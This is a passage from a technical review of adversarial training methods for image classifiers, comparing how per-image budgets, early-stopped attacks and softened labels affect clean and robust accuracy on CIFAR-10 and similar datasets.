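At the standard budget of 8, MMA training shows no clear advantage in robustness. A second run with a cap of 32 scored 45.95%, below the network trained at a fixed budget of 8. Its advantage over a fixed budget is that a badly chosen cap does little harm. Doubling the fixed budget from 8 to 16 reduced clean accuracy by 16 points, while raising the cap from 12 to 32 reduced it by 4. TRADES did better than any of these networks at a budget of 8, with 52.92% robust and 84.92% clean accuracy, but it used a larger network.

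Ding and colleagues also tracked the L2 margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images. After training with a fixed budget of 2.5, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after MMA training with a cap of 3. They conclude that fixed-budget training fails to enlarge the margins of difficult images. Many of the images with margins below 0.05 are probably ones that the network misclassifies, since the error rate on unmodified test images was 34.8% after fixed-budget training and 17.9% after MMA training.

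On MNIST, MMA training with a cap of 0.45 had 98.95% clean accuracy, and its robust accuracy was 92.59% at 0.3 and 85.24% at 0.4. Training with a fixed budget of 0.45 failed completely, but gradually increasing the budget to 0.45 gave slightly higher robust accuracy than MMA training, with 93.29% at 0.3 and 87.28% at 0.4. Ding and colleagues suspect that MNIST is easy enough for a single schedule to suit every image. As with the Voronoi cells, the scores at 0.4 are too high, because a perfect classifier would score only about 12%. Although MMA training adapted the budget to each digit, it still appears to have produced a network whose prediction usually stays the same when the true class changes.

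### What stronger attacks found

Fakorede and colleagues compared MMA training with standard adversarial training on a WideResNet-34-10 at a budget of 8. Clean accuracy was almost the same, at about 86%. MMA training scored higher against PGD with 20 steps (57.12% versus 56.12%) and the Carlini and Wagner attack (57.59% versus 54.95%), but much lower against AutoAttack (44.52% versus 51.92%). *One-vs-the-Rest Loss* found the same pattern in a group of methods that included MMA training.

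The original experiments already contained a warning. The table below shows how much transfer attacks lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Budget | Direct PGD only | With transfer attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget of 8 | 8 | 46.49% | 46.47% |
| MMA, cap of 32 | 8 | 50.20% | 47.18% |
| Fixed budget of 8 | 16 | 12.37% | 12.33% |
| MMA, cap of 32 | 16 | 30.01% | 18.91% |

An attacker with direct access to a network should do at least as well as one who borrows perturbations made for another network. PGD run directly on the MMA network evidently missed many successful perturbations. Ding and colleagues had noticed that the loss was unusually flat around the network's inputs, which gives PGD little gradient to follow. They added the unmodified images to the training loss to make it steeper, and this reduced the gap at a budget of 8 from 7.4 points to 3.0. They also ran a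 gradient-free attack on the first 100 test images, and it found no errors that PGD had missed.

A flat loss affects training as well as testing. MMA training uses PGD to find the nearest misclassified point, so if PGD misses that point, the method overestimates the margin and may skip an image whose margin is still too small.

### Friendly adversarial training

*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a problem that can arise after an attack crosses the model boundary. PGD keeps raising the loss until it runs out of steps, so it may move an example deep into the region that the network assigns to another class, among natural examples of that class. Training then has to give neighbouring points different labels, which Zhang and colleagues call the cross-over mixture problem.

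Zhang and colleagues illustrate the mixing of classes with points in a plane, where the last five of ten PGD steps move examples of one class in among those of the other. Photographs need not mix this way in pixel space, since an attack with a budget of 8 leaves a CIFAR-10 image far from every natural image of another class. For these, they looked instead at the output of the seventh layer of a small network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes. The natural images formed two separate groups. Images attacked with 20 steps of PGD were heavily mixed, but stopping each attack as soon as the network misclassified the image largely kept the groups apart. The mixing shows that the network's features have changed, which can happen whether or not a person would see a different object.

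FAT looks for the least harmful perturbation that still fools the network with some confidence. If it can't fool the network, it uses the most harmful perturbation, as usual. The algorithm needs only a small change to PGD, a counter τ for the number of extra steps:

1. Start from the original image.
2. If the network is wrong and τ is zero, stop.
3. If the network is wrong and τ is above zero, reduce τ by one.
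4. Take a PGD step, return to the ball if necessary, and repeat from step 2, up to a maximum of K steps.

Suppose K is 10, τ is 1 and the network first misclassifies the example after the fourth step. The attack takes one more step, and if the network is still wrong, training uses the result of that fifth step. If τ equals K, the method is ordinary adversarial training.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss on these milder examples plus the loss on natural ones is still an upper bound on the robust error. The proof requires a loss that is at least 1 wherever the network is wrong. Since the robust error counts each mistake as 1, the loss on even the mildest mistake is large enough for the bound to hold, and using it gives a tighter bound than using the worst mistake.

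Early stopping also saves computation. As the network becomes more robust, PGD needs more steps to fool it, so the attacks grow stronger during training without a schedule.

### What early stopping gained

When Zhang and colleagues increased τ, clean accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy levelled off after about two extra steps. They therefore recommend choosing τ between 0 and 3. Their main CIFAR-10 comparison used a WideResNet-32-10 and test attacks within about 8:

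| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| FAT, budget of 8 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| FAT, budget of 16 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |

At a budget of 8, FAT gained two points of clean accuracy and was about equally robust. At 16, it lost that gain but became more robust. Combining early stopping with TRADES on a WideResNet-34-10 produced a similar trade-off. At a budget of 8, clean accuracy rose from 84.92% to 86.60% and PGD accuracy fell from 56.61% to 55.98%. At 16, clean accuracy was 84.39% and PGD accuracy was 57.12%.

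The larger budget is possible because many attacks never use all of it. On CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training of a ResNet-18 failed at budgets above about 15, while FAT continued to work. With three extra steps, however, FAT also lost accuracy at budgets above about 23. Neither method did well against the Carlini and Wagner attack at budgets above about 19, so robustness to PGD again did not carry over to a different attack.

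These comparisons don't include AutoAttack, but Hameed and Buesser (2022), in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, used it to test a related idea. They saved the perturbed image when PGD first fooled the network, let the attack continue, and trained on both versions. They combined this with methods that prevent robust overfitting, a decline in robust accuracy when adversarial training goes on too long. One of these methods, temporal ensembling, discourages predictions that depart from the average of earlier ones. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adding the boundary examples to temporal ensembling raised clean accuracy from 82.11% to 83.99%, while AutoAttack accuracy barely changed, from 49.99% to 50.17%. On CIFAR-100, adding them to a combination of two such methods raised clean accuracy from 56.60% to 62.50% and lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 27.08% to 26.57%.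 These figures are averages over five runs.

Mild examples can therefore improve clean accuracy with little loss of robustness, at least when training also includes the full attack. FAT drops the full attack whenever a milder one succeeds.

### Where each attack ends

In the one-dimensional example, the class A input is at −0.02, the true boundary is at 0 and the fixed budget is 0.031. The table gives the point where each attack ends if FAT takes steps of 2/255 with τ at zero and MMA training has a cap above 0.032. Training labels all these points A, whichever side of the true boundary they are on.

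| Model boundary | Ordinary PGD | FAT | MMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | +0.011 | +0.0035 | 0 |
| +0.012 (overstretched) | +0.011 | +0.011 | +0.012 |

When the model boundary is correct, stopping early moves the training point much closer to class A. When the boundary is overstretched, FAT offers no protection, because no attack within the budget fools the network and so PGD runs all its steps. MMA training moves the point even further into class B than the fixed budget allows.

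MMA training can also create this error. Even if the model boundary is correct, lowering the loss at 0 under label A pushes the boundary to the right, and only the cap or class B examples on the other side will stop it. The method finds each image's current margin and trains the model to enlarge it. This is useful if the true boundary is farther away than the model's, and harmful if it isn't.

### When the margin is too large

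Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off*, found that adversarial training enlarges a network's margin in certain adversarial directions more than robustness requires. They attribute the loss of clean accuracy to this excess margin.

To reduce excessive margins, helper-based adversarial training (HAT) adds examples beyond the boundary and gives them a label other than the original one. Ordinary adversarial examples push the boundary away from an image, and these helper examples push it back. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli describe the helper examples as wrongly labelled, but "deer" is the correct label if the perturbation has turned a bird into a deer. HAT uses an ordinarily trained network as its reference instead of human judgments, so what counts as an excessive margin also depends on a model.

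Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, accept this diagnosis but blame the uniform budget. As they raised the fixed budget, each increase added less robustness and clean accuracy kept falling. Their method, moderate-margin adversarial training (MMAT), sorts training images into grades by their margins. They first estimate the margins with DeepFool, an attack that treats the nearby boundary as flat and moves towards it until the network errs. Because this is slow, they then switch to the network's highest class score as a substitute:

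| Training image | Budget |
|---|---|
| Misclassified | 0 |
| Highest score up to 2 | 5 |
| Highest score above 2 and up to 6 | 10 |
| Highest score above 6 | 15 |

MMAT also keeps the network's outputs on natural images close to those of a teacher network trained adversarially with a budget of 6. It adds a loss term that penalises high probabilities for wrong classes.

The number of images with small budgets mattered more than their exact size. Raising the first threshold from 2 to 4 put more images in the lowest grade. Clean accuracy rose from 85.32% to 87.71%, but accuracy against PGD fell from 55.58% to 52.13%. Changing the lowest budget from 5 to 3 or 7 moved both accuracies by less than one point. If 5 were close to the distance at which these images change class, a budget of 7 might have reduced accuracy more, but we can't tell from this experiment because nobody labelled the attacked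 images.

### The four methods compared

All the figures below are for CIFAR-10 with attacks within about 8. The PGD attacks have 20 steps.

| Source and network | Method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fakorede and colleagues, WideResNet-34-10 | Standard | 86.21% | 56.12% | 51.92% |
| | MMA | 86.29% | 57.12% | 44.52% |
| Zhang and colleagues, WideResNet-32-10 | Standard | 87.30% | 45.80% | – |
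| | FAT, budget of 8 | 89.34% | 46.13% | – |
| Liang and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Standard | 83.50% | 52.69% | 47.67% |
| | HAT | 85.95% | 52.49% | 47.28% |
| | MMAT | 85.32% | 55.58% | 48.49% |

Only figures from the same source are comparable. Standard adversarial training scores from 45.80% to 56.12% against PGD, and the smaller ResNet-18 scores higher than the WideResNet-32-10. Training and PGD settings can thus affect the results more than the choice of method does. Even within the second group, the comparison is inexact, because Zhang and colleagues took the standard result from an earlier paper.

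Of the four methods, only HAT and MMAT have been compared directly. Both improved clean accuracy by about two points over standard training. MMAT beat standard training by 2.9 points against PGD but by only 0.8 against AutoAttack, where HAT was slightly worse than standard training. Liang and colleagues chose the point in training with the best robust accuracy on the test set, which tends to inflate results.

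The ranking of HAT and MMAT is also uncertain. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's code repository lists 84.90% clean and 49.08% robust accuracy for HAT on a ResNet-18 without extra data. If that robust accuracy was measured with AutoAttack, it is higher than MMAT's 48.49%. On SVHN, MMAT had the highest clean accuracy (93.45%) of the methods Liang and colleagues tested, but TRADES had higher accuracy under AutoAttack (53.44%, compared with 52.13% for MMAT).

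## Keeping a large budget and changing the training label

In the one-dimensional example, moving the class A input from −0.02 to +0.011 is harmful only because training still labels it A. The methods so far limit the move, but a program could instead allow it and change the label to B or to a mixture such as 40% A and 60% B. A mixture would also suit the roughly 440 attacked CIFAR-10 photographs in which the raters in Bartoldson and colleagues' study found no clear object, since no single class is right for these images.

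### The old label as noise

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, treat an image's true label as a set of probabilities, one for each class. A blurry photograph might be a bird with probability 0.8 and a deer with probability 0.2. An attack can shift these probabilities, but adversarial training copies the label of the original image. Label noise is the share of training examples whose assigned label differs from the true one. To measure how far the assigned probabilities are from the true ones, they use the total variation distance:

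distance = ½ × the sum over all classes of |assigned probability − true probability|

The label noise is at least the average of this distance, apart from a sampling error that shrinks as the training set grows. Suppose an attack on a clear photograph lowers the true probability of "bird" from 1 to 0.9 and spreads the other 0.1 over nine classes. The distance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. If every image changed this much, at least 10% of the labels would be wrong, although "bird" would still be the best single label for this photograph. Label noise can therefore arise from perturbations much smaller than the class-change distance, epsilon*(x), where even a perfectly chosen budget would not remove it.

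Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the noise when the attacker knows the true probabilities. The bound at first grows in proportion to epsilon, and it is higher for datasets with more ambiguous images. If every original image has only one possible label, the bound is never above zero, so the theorem does not cover the bird example.

A second theorem covers attacks on a trained network. Its bound subtracts an allowance for the difference between the network's probabilities and the true ones. This allowance is always larger than the change an attack can make to the network's probabilities, so the second bound is never above zero either. The argument for label noise in real training therefore has to come from experiments.

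### Does label noise cause robust overfitting?

Dong, Liu and Shang attribute robust overfitting, the late decline in robust accuracy on test images, to label noise and offer several experiments on CIFAR-10:

- They attacked 5,000 training images once, kept the results fixed and gave a new network ordinary training on them. With perturbations of 16/255, the network overfitted. With the unmodified images, it did not.
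- Random noise of up to 80/255 caused no overfitting, so a large perturbation alone is not enough.
- In adversarial training, overfitting depended on the budget and on the images. Small budgets prevented it, as did training only on images that a group of networks classified confidently.
- When training continued past 1,000 epochs, a large network's robust error eventually fell again. In ordinary training, researchers had seen this second fall mainly when many labels were wrong.

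Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, give a similar explanation. They trained two networks separately and ranked the training images by each network's loss under attack. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.85. They take this as a sign that the difficulty of the high-loss images, whose labels may be noisy, is a property of the dataset. But a clear photograph of a bird in an unusual pose would probably be difficult for both networks, even though its label is right.

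A newer experiment is harder to reconcile with the label-noise explanation. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), researchers randomly shuffled the labels of "unlearnable" training images and left the other labels alone. The network still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the shuffled images, and its robust accuracy on test images fell just as it did with the correct labels. If wrong labels caused the decline, adding many more of them should have made it worse. The paper concludes that the network memorises these images as arbitrary patterns, whatever their labels. Softer labels could still help, because the network would no longer have to fit such images with full confidence, but that benefit would not show that the old labels were wrong.

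### Labels from an earlier network

Dong, Liu and Shang first train a network in the usual adversarial way, then use its probabilities to relabel attacked images for a second network. They adjust the probabilities in two ways. A temperature T divides the first network's class scores before the program converts them to probabilities, so a value above 1 makes the network less confident. The program then mixes the result with the old label:

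new label = λ × (first network's probabilities at temperature T) + (1 − λ) × old label

It chooses T and λ to minimise the loss on attacked validation images, which gave T = 1.47 and λ = 0.8 for CIFAR-10. Suppose the first network, after the temperature adjustment, gives the attacked bird from the discussion of DAAT a probability of 0.55 for "deer" and 0.35 for "bird". The new label is then 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44 for deer and 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 = 0.48 for bird, so the original class stays slightly ahead.

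The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack at 8/255. "Best" is the point in training with the highest robust accuracy, and "last" is the end of training.

| Training labels | Clean, best | Clean, last | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old labels | 82.67% | 84.91% | 47.35% | 41.42% |
| Relabelled, T = 2 and λ = 0.5 | 82.89% | 85.49% | 48.76% | 46.33% |
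| Relabelled, T and λ chosen automatically | 84.26% | 84.47% | 49.05% | 48.80% |

Relabelling almost eliminates the late decline, but it raises the best robust accuracy by less than two points. Other ways of softening labels do about as well. Dong, Xu and colleagues used temporal ensembling, the penalty for departing from earlier predictions, and reached 50.59% at the best point and 49.62% at the end, compared with 47.74% and 41.84% for their ordinary adversarial training. Label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the old class to all the others in the same way for every image, raised the best accuracy to 49.02%, though it still fell to 44.39%. So some of the gain does not require estimating each image's true label. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) notes that researchers still lack a unified account of why softened labels help.

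### A softer label for a larger budget

Customized adversarial training, by Cheng and colleagues, changes both the budget and the label. Their argument is that a perfect classifier should give two classes 50% each at a point on the boundary between them, while the usual training target there is 100% for the old class. The 2020 version works as follows:

1. Every image starts with a budget of zero.
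2. In each epoch, the program attacks the image within its current budget plus 0.005, or about 1.3/255.
3. If the attack fails, the larger value becomes the new budget, up to a cap of 8/255. If it succeeds, the budget stays where it was.
4. The program softens the label according to the budget and trains on the attacked image. Since training needs an attack anyway, adjusting the budget costs almost nothing.

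The label formula is

new label = (1 − c × epsilon) × old label + c × epsilon × u

where c is 10 and u is a random set of class probabilities, with every possible set equally likely. Suppose a bird image has a budget of 0.02. The old label then has a weight of 0.8 and the random probabilities have a weight of 0.2. If u happens to contain 0.05 for "bird" and 0.30 for "deer", the new label is 0.81 bird and 0.06 deer, and the other eight classes share 0.13. Averaged over many draws, the labels for ten classes are:

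| Budget | Old class | Each of the nine other classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.955 | 0.005 |
| 0.010 | 0.910 | 0.010 |
| 0.020 | 0.820 | 0.020 |
| 0.031 (8/255) | 0.718 | 0.031 |

The old class always keeps at least 68% of the label, so it remains the largest part even when the picture's true class has changed. The label also doesn't depend on what the attacked picture looks like. When a bird has come to resemble a deer, its label gives "truck" as much weight as "deer" on average.

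The method also softens the wrong labels. A budget grows only when attacks fail, so the softest labels go to the images on which the network is hardest to fool. The problem is worse in the version that Cheng and colleagues published in 2022, where a successful attack resets the budget to zero before the program computes the label, so an image that has just fooled the network gets its old label at full strength. If the attack has turned a bird into a deer and the network classifies it as a deer, the training label is still "bird" with complete certainty, which is the opposite of the stated motivation.

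### Scores that depend on the attack

For a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Cheng and colleagues reported 93.48% clean accuracy and robust accuracy of 73.38% against PGD and 61.88% against the Carlini and Wagner attack. A variant with an extra loss term, which widens the gap between the score of the old class and the others, reached 71.67% against the Carlini and Wagner attack, with 89.61% clean accuracy. Four years later, Bartoldson and colleagues used far more training data and set a record that was only about as high, though they measured it against AutoAttack.

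Results for a smaller network, a VGG-16, give reason to distrust the PGD figures:

| Training of the VGG-16 | Clean accuracy | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 80.32% | 36.63% |
| Softened labels only | 80.25% | 43.0% |
| Adaptive budgets only | 87.91% | 38.59% |
| Both | 84.22% | 75.54% |

Each part alone adds 2 to 6 points, and together they add 39. But in the 2022 paper's main comparison, the VGG-16's accuracy was 75.17% against PGD with 1,000 steps and 20 restarts, and 50.08% against the Carlini and Wagner attack with the same effort. PGD therefore overstated robust accuracy by at least 25 points. The network still did much better than one with standard training, which had 36.8% accuracy against the Carlini and Wagner attack. Neither version of the paper includes an AutoAttack result.

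Label smoothing can cause this kind of error. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) found that PGD gave very high but false robustness estimates for networks trained with smoothed labels and single-step attacks, because the smoothing left PGD without a useful gradient. The effect was much weaker with multi-step training attacks. Since customized adversarial training uses ten steps, smoothing may explain only part of the gap.

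### Separating changes that people would notice

Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, wanted networks that withstand CIFAR-10 attacks of up to 16/255, twice the usual budget. At that size, one of their attacked frogs looks partly like a deer. They divide the ball around an image x into two sets, using the label O that a person would give:

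- Oracle-invariant: images x′ in the ball with O(x′) = O(x)
- Oracle-sensitive: images x′ in the ball with O(x′) ≠ O(x)

Neither set depends on a model. Ideally, a network would keep its answer on the first set and give the person's new answer on the second. Any answer would be acceptable for images that people can't label. Addepalli and colleagues assume that the second set is empty at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The later human study suggests that this assumption is wrong for at least a few percent of images.

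Asking people to sort attacked images during training would be too expensive, so their method, oracle-aligned adversarial training (OA-AT), uses two attacks that should each produce mostly one kind. For oracle-sensitive images it runs PGD on the network in training, because large attacks on a robust network tend to resemble another class. For oracle-invariant images it adds a penalty to the attack, which now maximises

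loss − w × LPIPS(x, x′)

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) measures how much a neural network's internal features differ between two images. Its distances match human judgements of similarity fairly well. The penalty pushes the attacker towards changes that raise the loss without altering these features. A weight w of 1 was enough to make most attacked images look like the originals, while larger weights made the attack too weak to fool the network under attack.

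LPIPS normally uses AlexNet, an ordinary network, but Addepalli and colleagues found that this version could not distinguish the two kinds of attack. An adversarially trained network could, so they compute LPIPS with a running average of the network they are training. They tested this choice without human labels, counting all attacks on a robust network as oracle-sensitive and all attacks on an ordinary network as oracle-invariant. The result therefore shows that robust features distinguish attacks on robust networks from attacks on ordinary ones, but not that they detect a change of class.

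### Mixed predictions as targets

For an oracle-sensitive image, the program first finds a perturbation within a larger reference budget, 24/255 on CIFAR-10. It then cuts every pixel change back to the current budget and trains the network on the result, with the target

target = α × prediction for the clean image + (1 − α) × prediction for the reference image

Suppose the network assigns the clean image a probability of 0.90 for "frog" and 0.02 for "deer", and assigns the reference image 0.20 for "frog" and 0.70 for "deer". With α at 0.8, the lowest value in the schedule, the target is 0.76 frog and 0.16 deer. A new class can have the highest probability in the target only if the network was already unsure about the clean image, with the old class ahead by less than 25 percentage points.

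In the one-dimensional example, a budget of 16/255 moves the input from −0.02 to +0.043, and the reference point is at +0.074. Even the overstretched classifier, which switches to B at +0.012, outputs B at the reference point, so the larger reference budget compensates for a small error in the model boundary. But if the classifier is certain of A at the original input and B at the reference point, the target shifts only to 80% A and 20% B, although the perturbed input is entirely B.

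Training begins with small budgets and introduces the two kinds of attack only near the end:

| Part of training | Budget | Attacks and targets |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4/255 | Ordinary attacks, with the prediction for the clean image as target |
| Second and third quarters | Rises from 4/255 to 12/255 | Same as above |
| Last quarter | Rises from 12/255 to 16/255 | Alternates between oracle-sensitive attacks with mixed targets and LPIPS attacks with the clean prediction as target |

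During the last quarter of training, α falls from 1 to 0.8 and w rises from 0 to 1. Every update also includes the ordinary loss on the clean image with its dataset label. For the first three quarters, training therefore pushes the model to give the same answer at budgets of up to 12/255, where some images have probably changed class.

### Results at 8/255 and 16/255

Simply raising the budget works badly. Addepalli and colleagues found that standard adversarial training at 16/255 reduced a ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.12% to 64.93%. Their main baseline is AWP, which adds a step to TRADES that perturbs the network's own parameters to make training harder. At 16/255, AWP lost about nine points of clean accuracy and became less robust, even to attacks of that size. The table below therefore compares OA-AT with AWP trained at 8/255:

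| Dataset and network | Method | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Gradient-free attacks, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | AWP | 80.47% | 49.87% | 27.20% | 19.23% |
| | OA-AT | 80.24% | 50.88% | 29.56% | 22.05% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | AWP | 85.36% | 56.17% | 30.87% | 23.11% |
| | OA-AT | 85.32% | 58.04% | 35.31% | 26.57% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | AWP, improved | 62.73% | 29.59% | 14.96% | 11.04% |
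| | OA-AT | 65.73% | 30.35% | 17.15% | 12.01% |

OA-AT is more robust in every comparison, at about the same or higher clean accuracy. Unlike the results for customized adversarial training, these results hold against many kinds of attack. AutoAttack was the strongest of nine attacks on the ResNet-18, and accuracy was more than four points higher under PGD with 1,000 restarts than under AutoAttack.

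At a budget of 16/255, an evaluation with AutoAttack may count correct answers as errors, because some of the attacked images have changed class. Addepalli and colleagues therefore rely mainly on Square and RayS, two gradient-free attacks that search by trial and error using only the network's outputs. These attacks' perturbations look like coarse patterns and seldom resemble another object, so the original label is more likely to be right. This claim rests on looking at examples, but using these attacks is a sensible way to test at a large budget when nobody can relabel the images.

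How much of the gain comes from treating the two kinds of image differently? The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time. The gradient attack here is a 100-step relative of PGD:

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean | Gradient attack, 8/255 | Gradient attack, 16/255 | Square, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80.24% | 51.40% | 22.73% | 31.16% |
| Without LPIPS | 78.47% | 50.60% | 24.05% | 31.37% |
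| Without mixed targets | 79.29% | 50.60% | 23.65% | 31.23% |
| Without either | 77.16% | 50.49% | 24.93% | 32.01% |
| Without either, and a fixed budget of 16/255 | 71.64% | 47.59% | 25.91% | 31.75% |

LPIPS and mixed targets together add 3.1 points of clean accuracy and 0.9 points of robustness at 8/255. Raising the budget gradually adds 5.5 and 2.9 points, so the schedule contributes more than these two oracle-related parts. The lower score against the gradient attack at 16/255 is expected if the full method lets the network follow real changes of class. However, accuracy against Square also falls, by 0.85 points, which is several times the variation between training runs, although the two parts were meant to preserve robustness to this kind of attack while giving it up elsewhere.

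### Contrast and the distance to another class

The same budget affects a low-contrast image more than a high-contrast one. Suppose an object is 20 brightness steps lighter than its background. With a budget of 16/255, an attacker can darken the object by 16 steps and lighten the background by 16, which leaves the object 12 steps darker than the background. If the object starts 150 steps lighter, it is still 118 steps lighter after the same attack.

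Addepalli and colleagues proposed that an image's contrast largely determines how small a perturbation can change its class. In the CIFAR-10 and SVHN pictures they show, low-contrast images come to look like something else at budgets that leave high-contrast images recognisable. Many SVHN house numbers have such low contrast that the researchers set the limit for harmless changes at 4/255 instead of 8/255.

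To measure contrast, they find the 20% of pixels that deviate most from the average and compute the variance of their brightness, averaged over the three colours. They then sort the test images by contrast, divide them into ten groups and compare OA-AT with AWP in each. OA-AT's advantage grows with contrast. They conclude that it comes from resisting attacks that preserve the class, since a network that only kept predicting the original label should gain most on low-contrast images, where attacks change the class more often.

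This is useful because contrast, unlike the margin, does not depend on a trained model and takes very little computation. A program could use it to set budgets, though OA-AT uses one schedule for all images. The evidence for the link is thin, however, because the researchers judged selected pictures themselves and did not measure the smallest perturbation that changes each image's class. Contrast also can't be the whole explanation. MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white, yet some change class under much smaller perturbations than others. The size needed depends on how much of a stroke has to appear or disappear.

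### Who supplies the new label

A perfect label for an attacked image would come from people, but none of these methods collects one. Dong, Liu and Shang use an earlier network instead, Cheng and colleagues use the size of the budget, and Addepalli and colleagues use the network being trained, both for its predictions and to compute LPIPS. HAT's helper examples have the same weakness because their labels come from an ordinary network.

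Dong, Liu and Shang give a proof that an adversarially trained network's probabilities approximate the true ones. The proof requires many training images to lie close together, so that their labels average out to the true probabilities, but CIFAR-10 images are too far apart for this. The direct comparison by Reznik and colleagues is also discouraging, since robust models matched people's labels less often than other people did.

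A perceptual distance doesn't solve the problem, because by the lemma of Tramèr and colleagues a perfectly aligned one would amount to a perfect classifier. LPIPS could still be good enough to keep most attacks from changing the class. A modest experiment could test this by having people label a random sample of images attacked at 16/255 with and without the LPIPS penalty. Their labels would also show whether 20% is a reasonable share for the new class in a mixed target, or whether Addepalli and colleagues chose a value that suits the benchmark. On that benchmark, clean accuracy fell as α approached 1, and robust accuracy fell when α was too low.

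## Smaller budgets for weakly classified examples: rules and tests from 2024 to 2026

A network's probabilities show how weakly it classifies an image. A formula can therefore convert them into a budget, without the trial attacks of IAAT or the boundary search of MMA training. Two recent methods use such formulas to give weakly classified images smaller budgets than securely classified ones. Another method gives larger budgets to the classes that are hardest for the network to classify. Budgets in this section are again in steps of 1/255.

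### A multiplier for each image

Fakorede and colleagues multiply the standard budget of 8 by a factor that depends on the image. Their first rule uses the gap between two of the network's probabilities:

gap = probability of the labelled class − highest probability of any other class

budget = 8 × exp(α × gap)

The gap is positive if the network is right, zero on the model boundary and negative if the network is wrong. For standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, α is 0.58, so the budget can range from 4.5 to 14.3. An image that the network barely gets right receives slightly more than the standard budget of 8, and only misclassified images receive less.

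The second rule takes all the classes into account:

spread = √( average over all classes of (probability of the class − probability of the labelled class)² )

budget = 8 × exp(α × spread)

Here α is 0.62, and the budget never falls below 8. Fakorede and colleagues treat a small spread as a sign of a weakly classified image, but a misclassified image can also have a large spread. If the network gives each of ten classes a probability of 10%, the spread is zero and the budget is 8. If it is completely certain of a wrong class, the spread is 0.32 and the budget is 9.7, although the classification is much worse.

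The reason for both rules is an approximation of what an attack does to the loss:

loss after the attack ≈ loss before it + epsilon × size of the gradient

Fakorede and colleagues add a lemma that images with a higher loss have a larger gradient. If so, a fixed epsilon raises the loss most for images that already have a high loss, and securely classified images need a larger budget to have a similar effect on training. The lemma need not hold in a deep network, where the size of the gradient also depends on the individual image. Their argument is about how much the network learns from an attacked image, and they assume that the original label is still correct.

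### How much of the gain comes from the warm-up

Training uses a budget of 4 for every image until the last 30 of 110 epochs, when the formula sets the budgets. The table shows the two effects separately for a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10. The budget ranges follow from the formula.

| Training | Possible budgets at the end | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget, no warm-up | 8 | 86.21% | 51.92% |
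| Gap rule, no warm-up | 4.5 to 14.3 | 84.39% | 53.87% |
| Warm-up, then gap rule with α = 0.1 | 7.2 to 8.8 | 88.93% | 51.67% |
| Warm-up, then gap rule with α = 0.58 | 4.5 to 14.3 | 86.82% | 54.16% |
| Warm-up, then gap rule with α = 1.2 | 2.4 to 26.6 | 83.75% | 53.50% |

With α at 0.1, every budget is close to 8, so the third row mostly shows the effect of the warm-up, which raises clean accuracy by 2.7 points and leaves robust accuracy almost unchanged. Raising α to 0.58 then lowers clean accuracy by 2.1 points and raises robust accuracy by 2.5 points.

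The network classifies most training images correctly, so a higher α mainly makes the budgets larger. A single budget of 10 or 12 after the same warm-up might produce a similar trade-off. Fakorede and colleagues do not report that comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gain requires a different budget for each image.

The rules also improved accuracy against AutoAttack on other datasets. These results are averages over three runs with a ResNet-18. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

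| Dataset | Training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Fixed budget | 84.10% | 47.95% |
| | Gap rule | 83.78% | 49.96% |
| | Spread rule | 83.56% | 50.01% |
| SVHN | Fixed budget | 92.27% | 45.94% |
| | Gap rule | 91.45% | 49.73% |
| | Spread rule | 91.06% | 48.58% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Fixed budget | 48.83% | 17.91% |
| | Gap rule | 51.21% | 19.75% |
| | Spread rule | 51.43% | 20.45% |

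Clean accuracy fell slightly on CIFAR-10 and SVHN but rose by more than two points on Tiny ImageNet. Both rules kept their advantage over standard training under AutoAttack, whereas MMA training did not.

### Ranking the images in a batch

In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study a form of adversarial training that needs less computation because each attack takes a single gradient step. A network trained this way can learn to resist the single-step attack but suddenly lose nearly all its robustness to stronger ones, a failure called catastrophic overfitting.

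To find out which images cause the failure, Zhao and colleagues sorted each batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images by the network's confidence in the labelled class and divided it into four groups. They raised the budget of one group to 16 and left the others at 8. Training stayed stable when the larger budget went to images the network classified confidently, but tended to collapse when it went to those with the lowest confidence.

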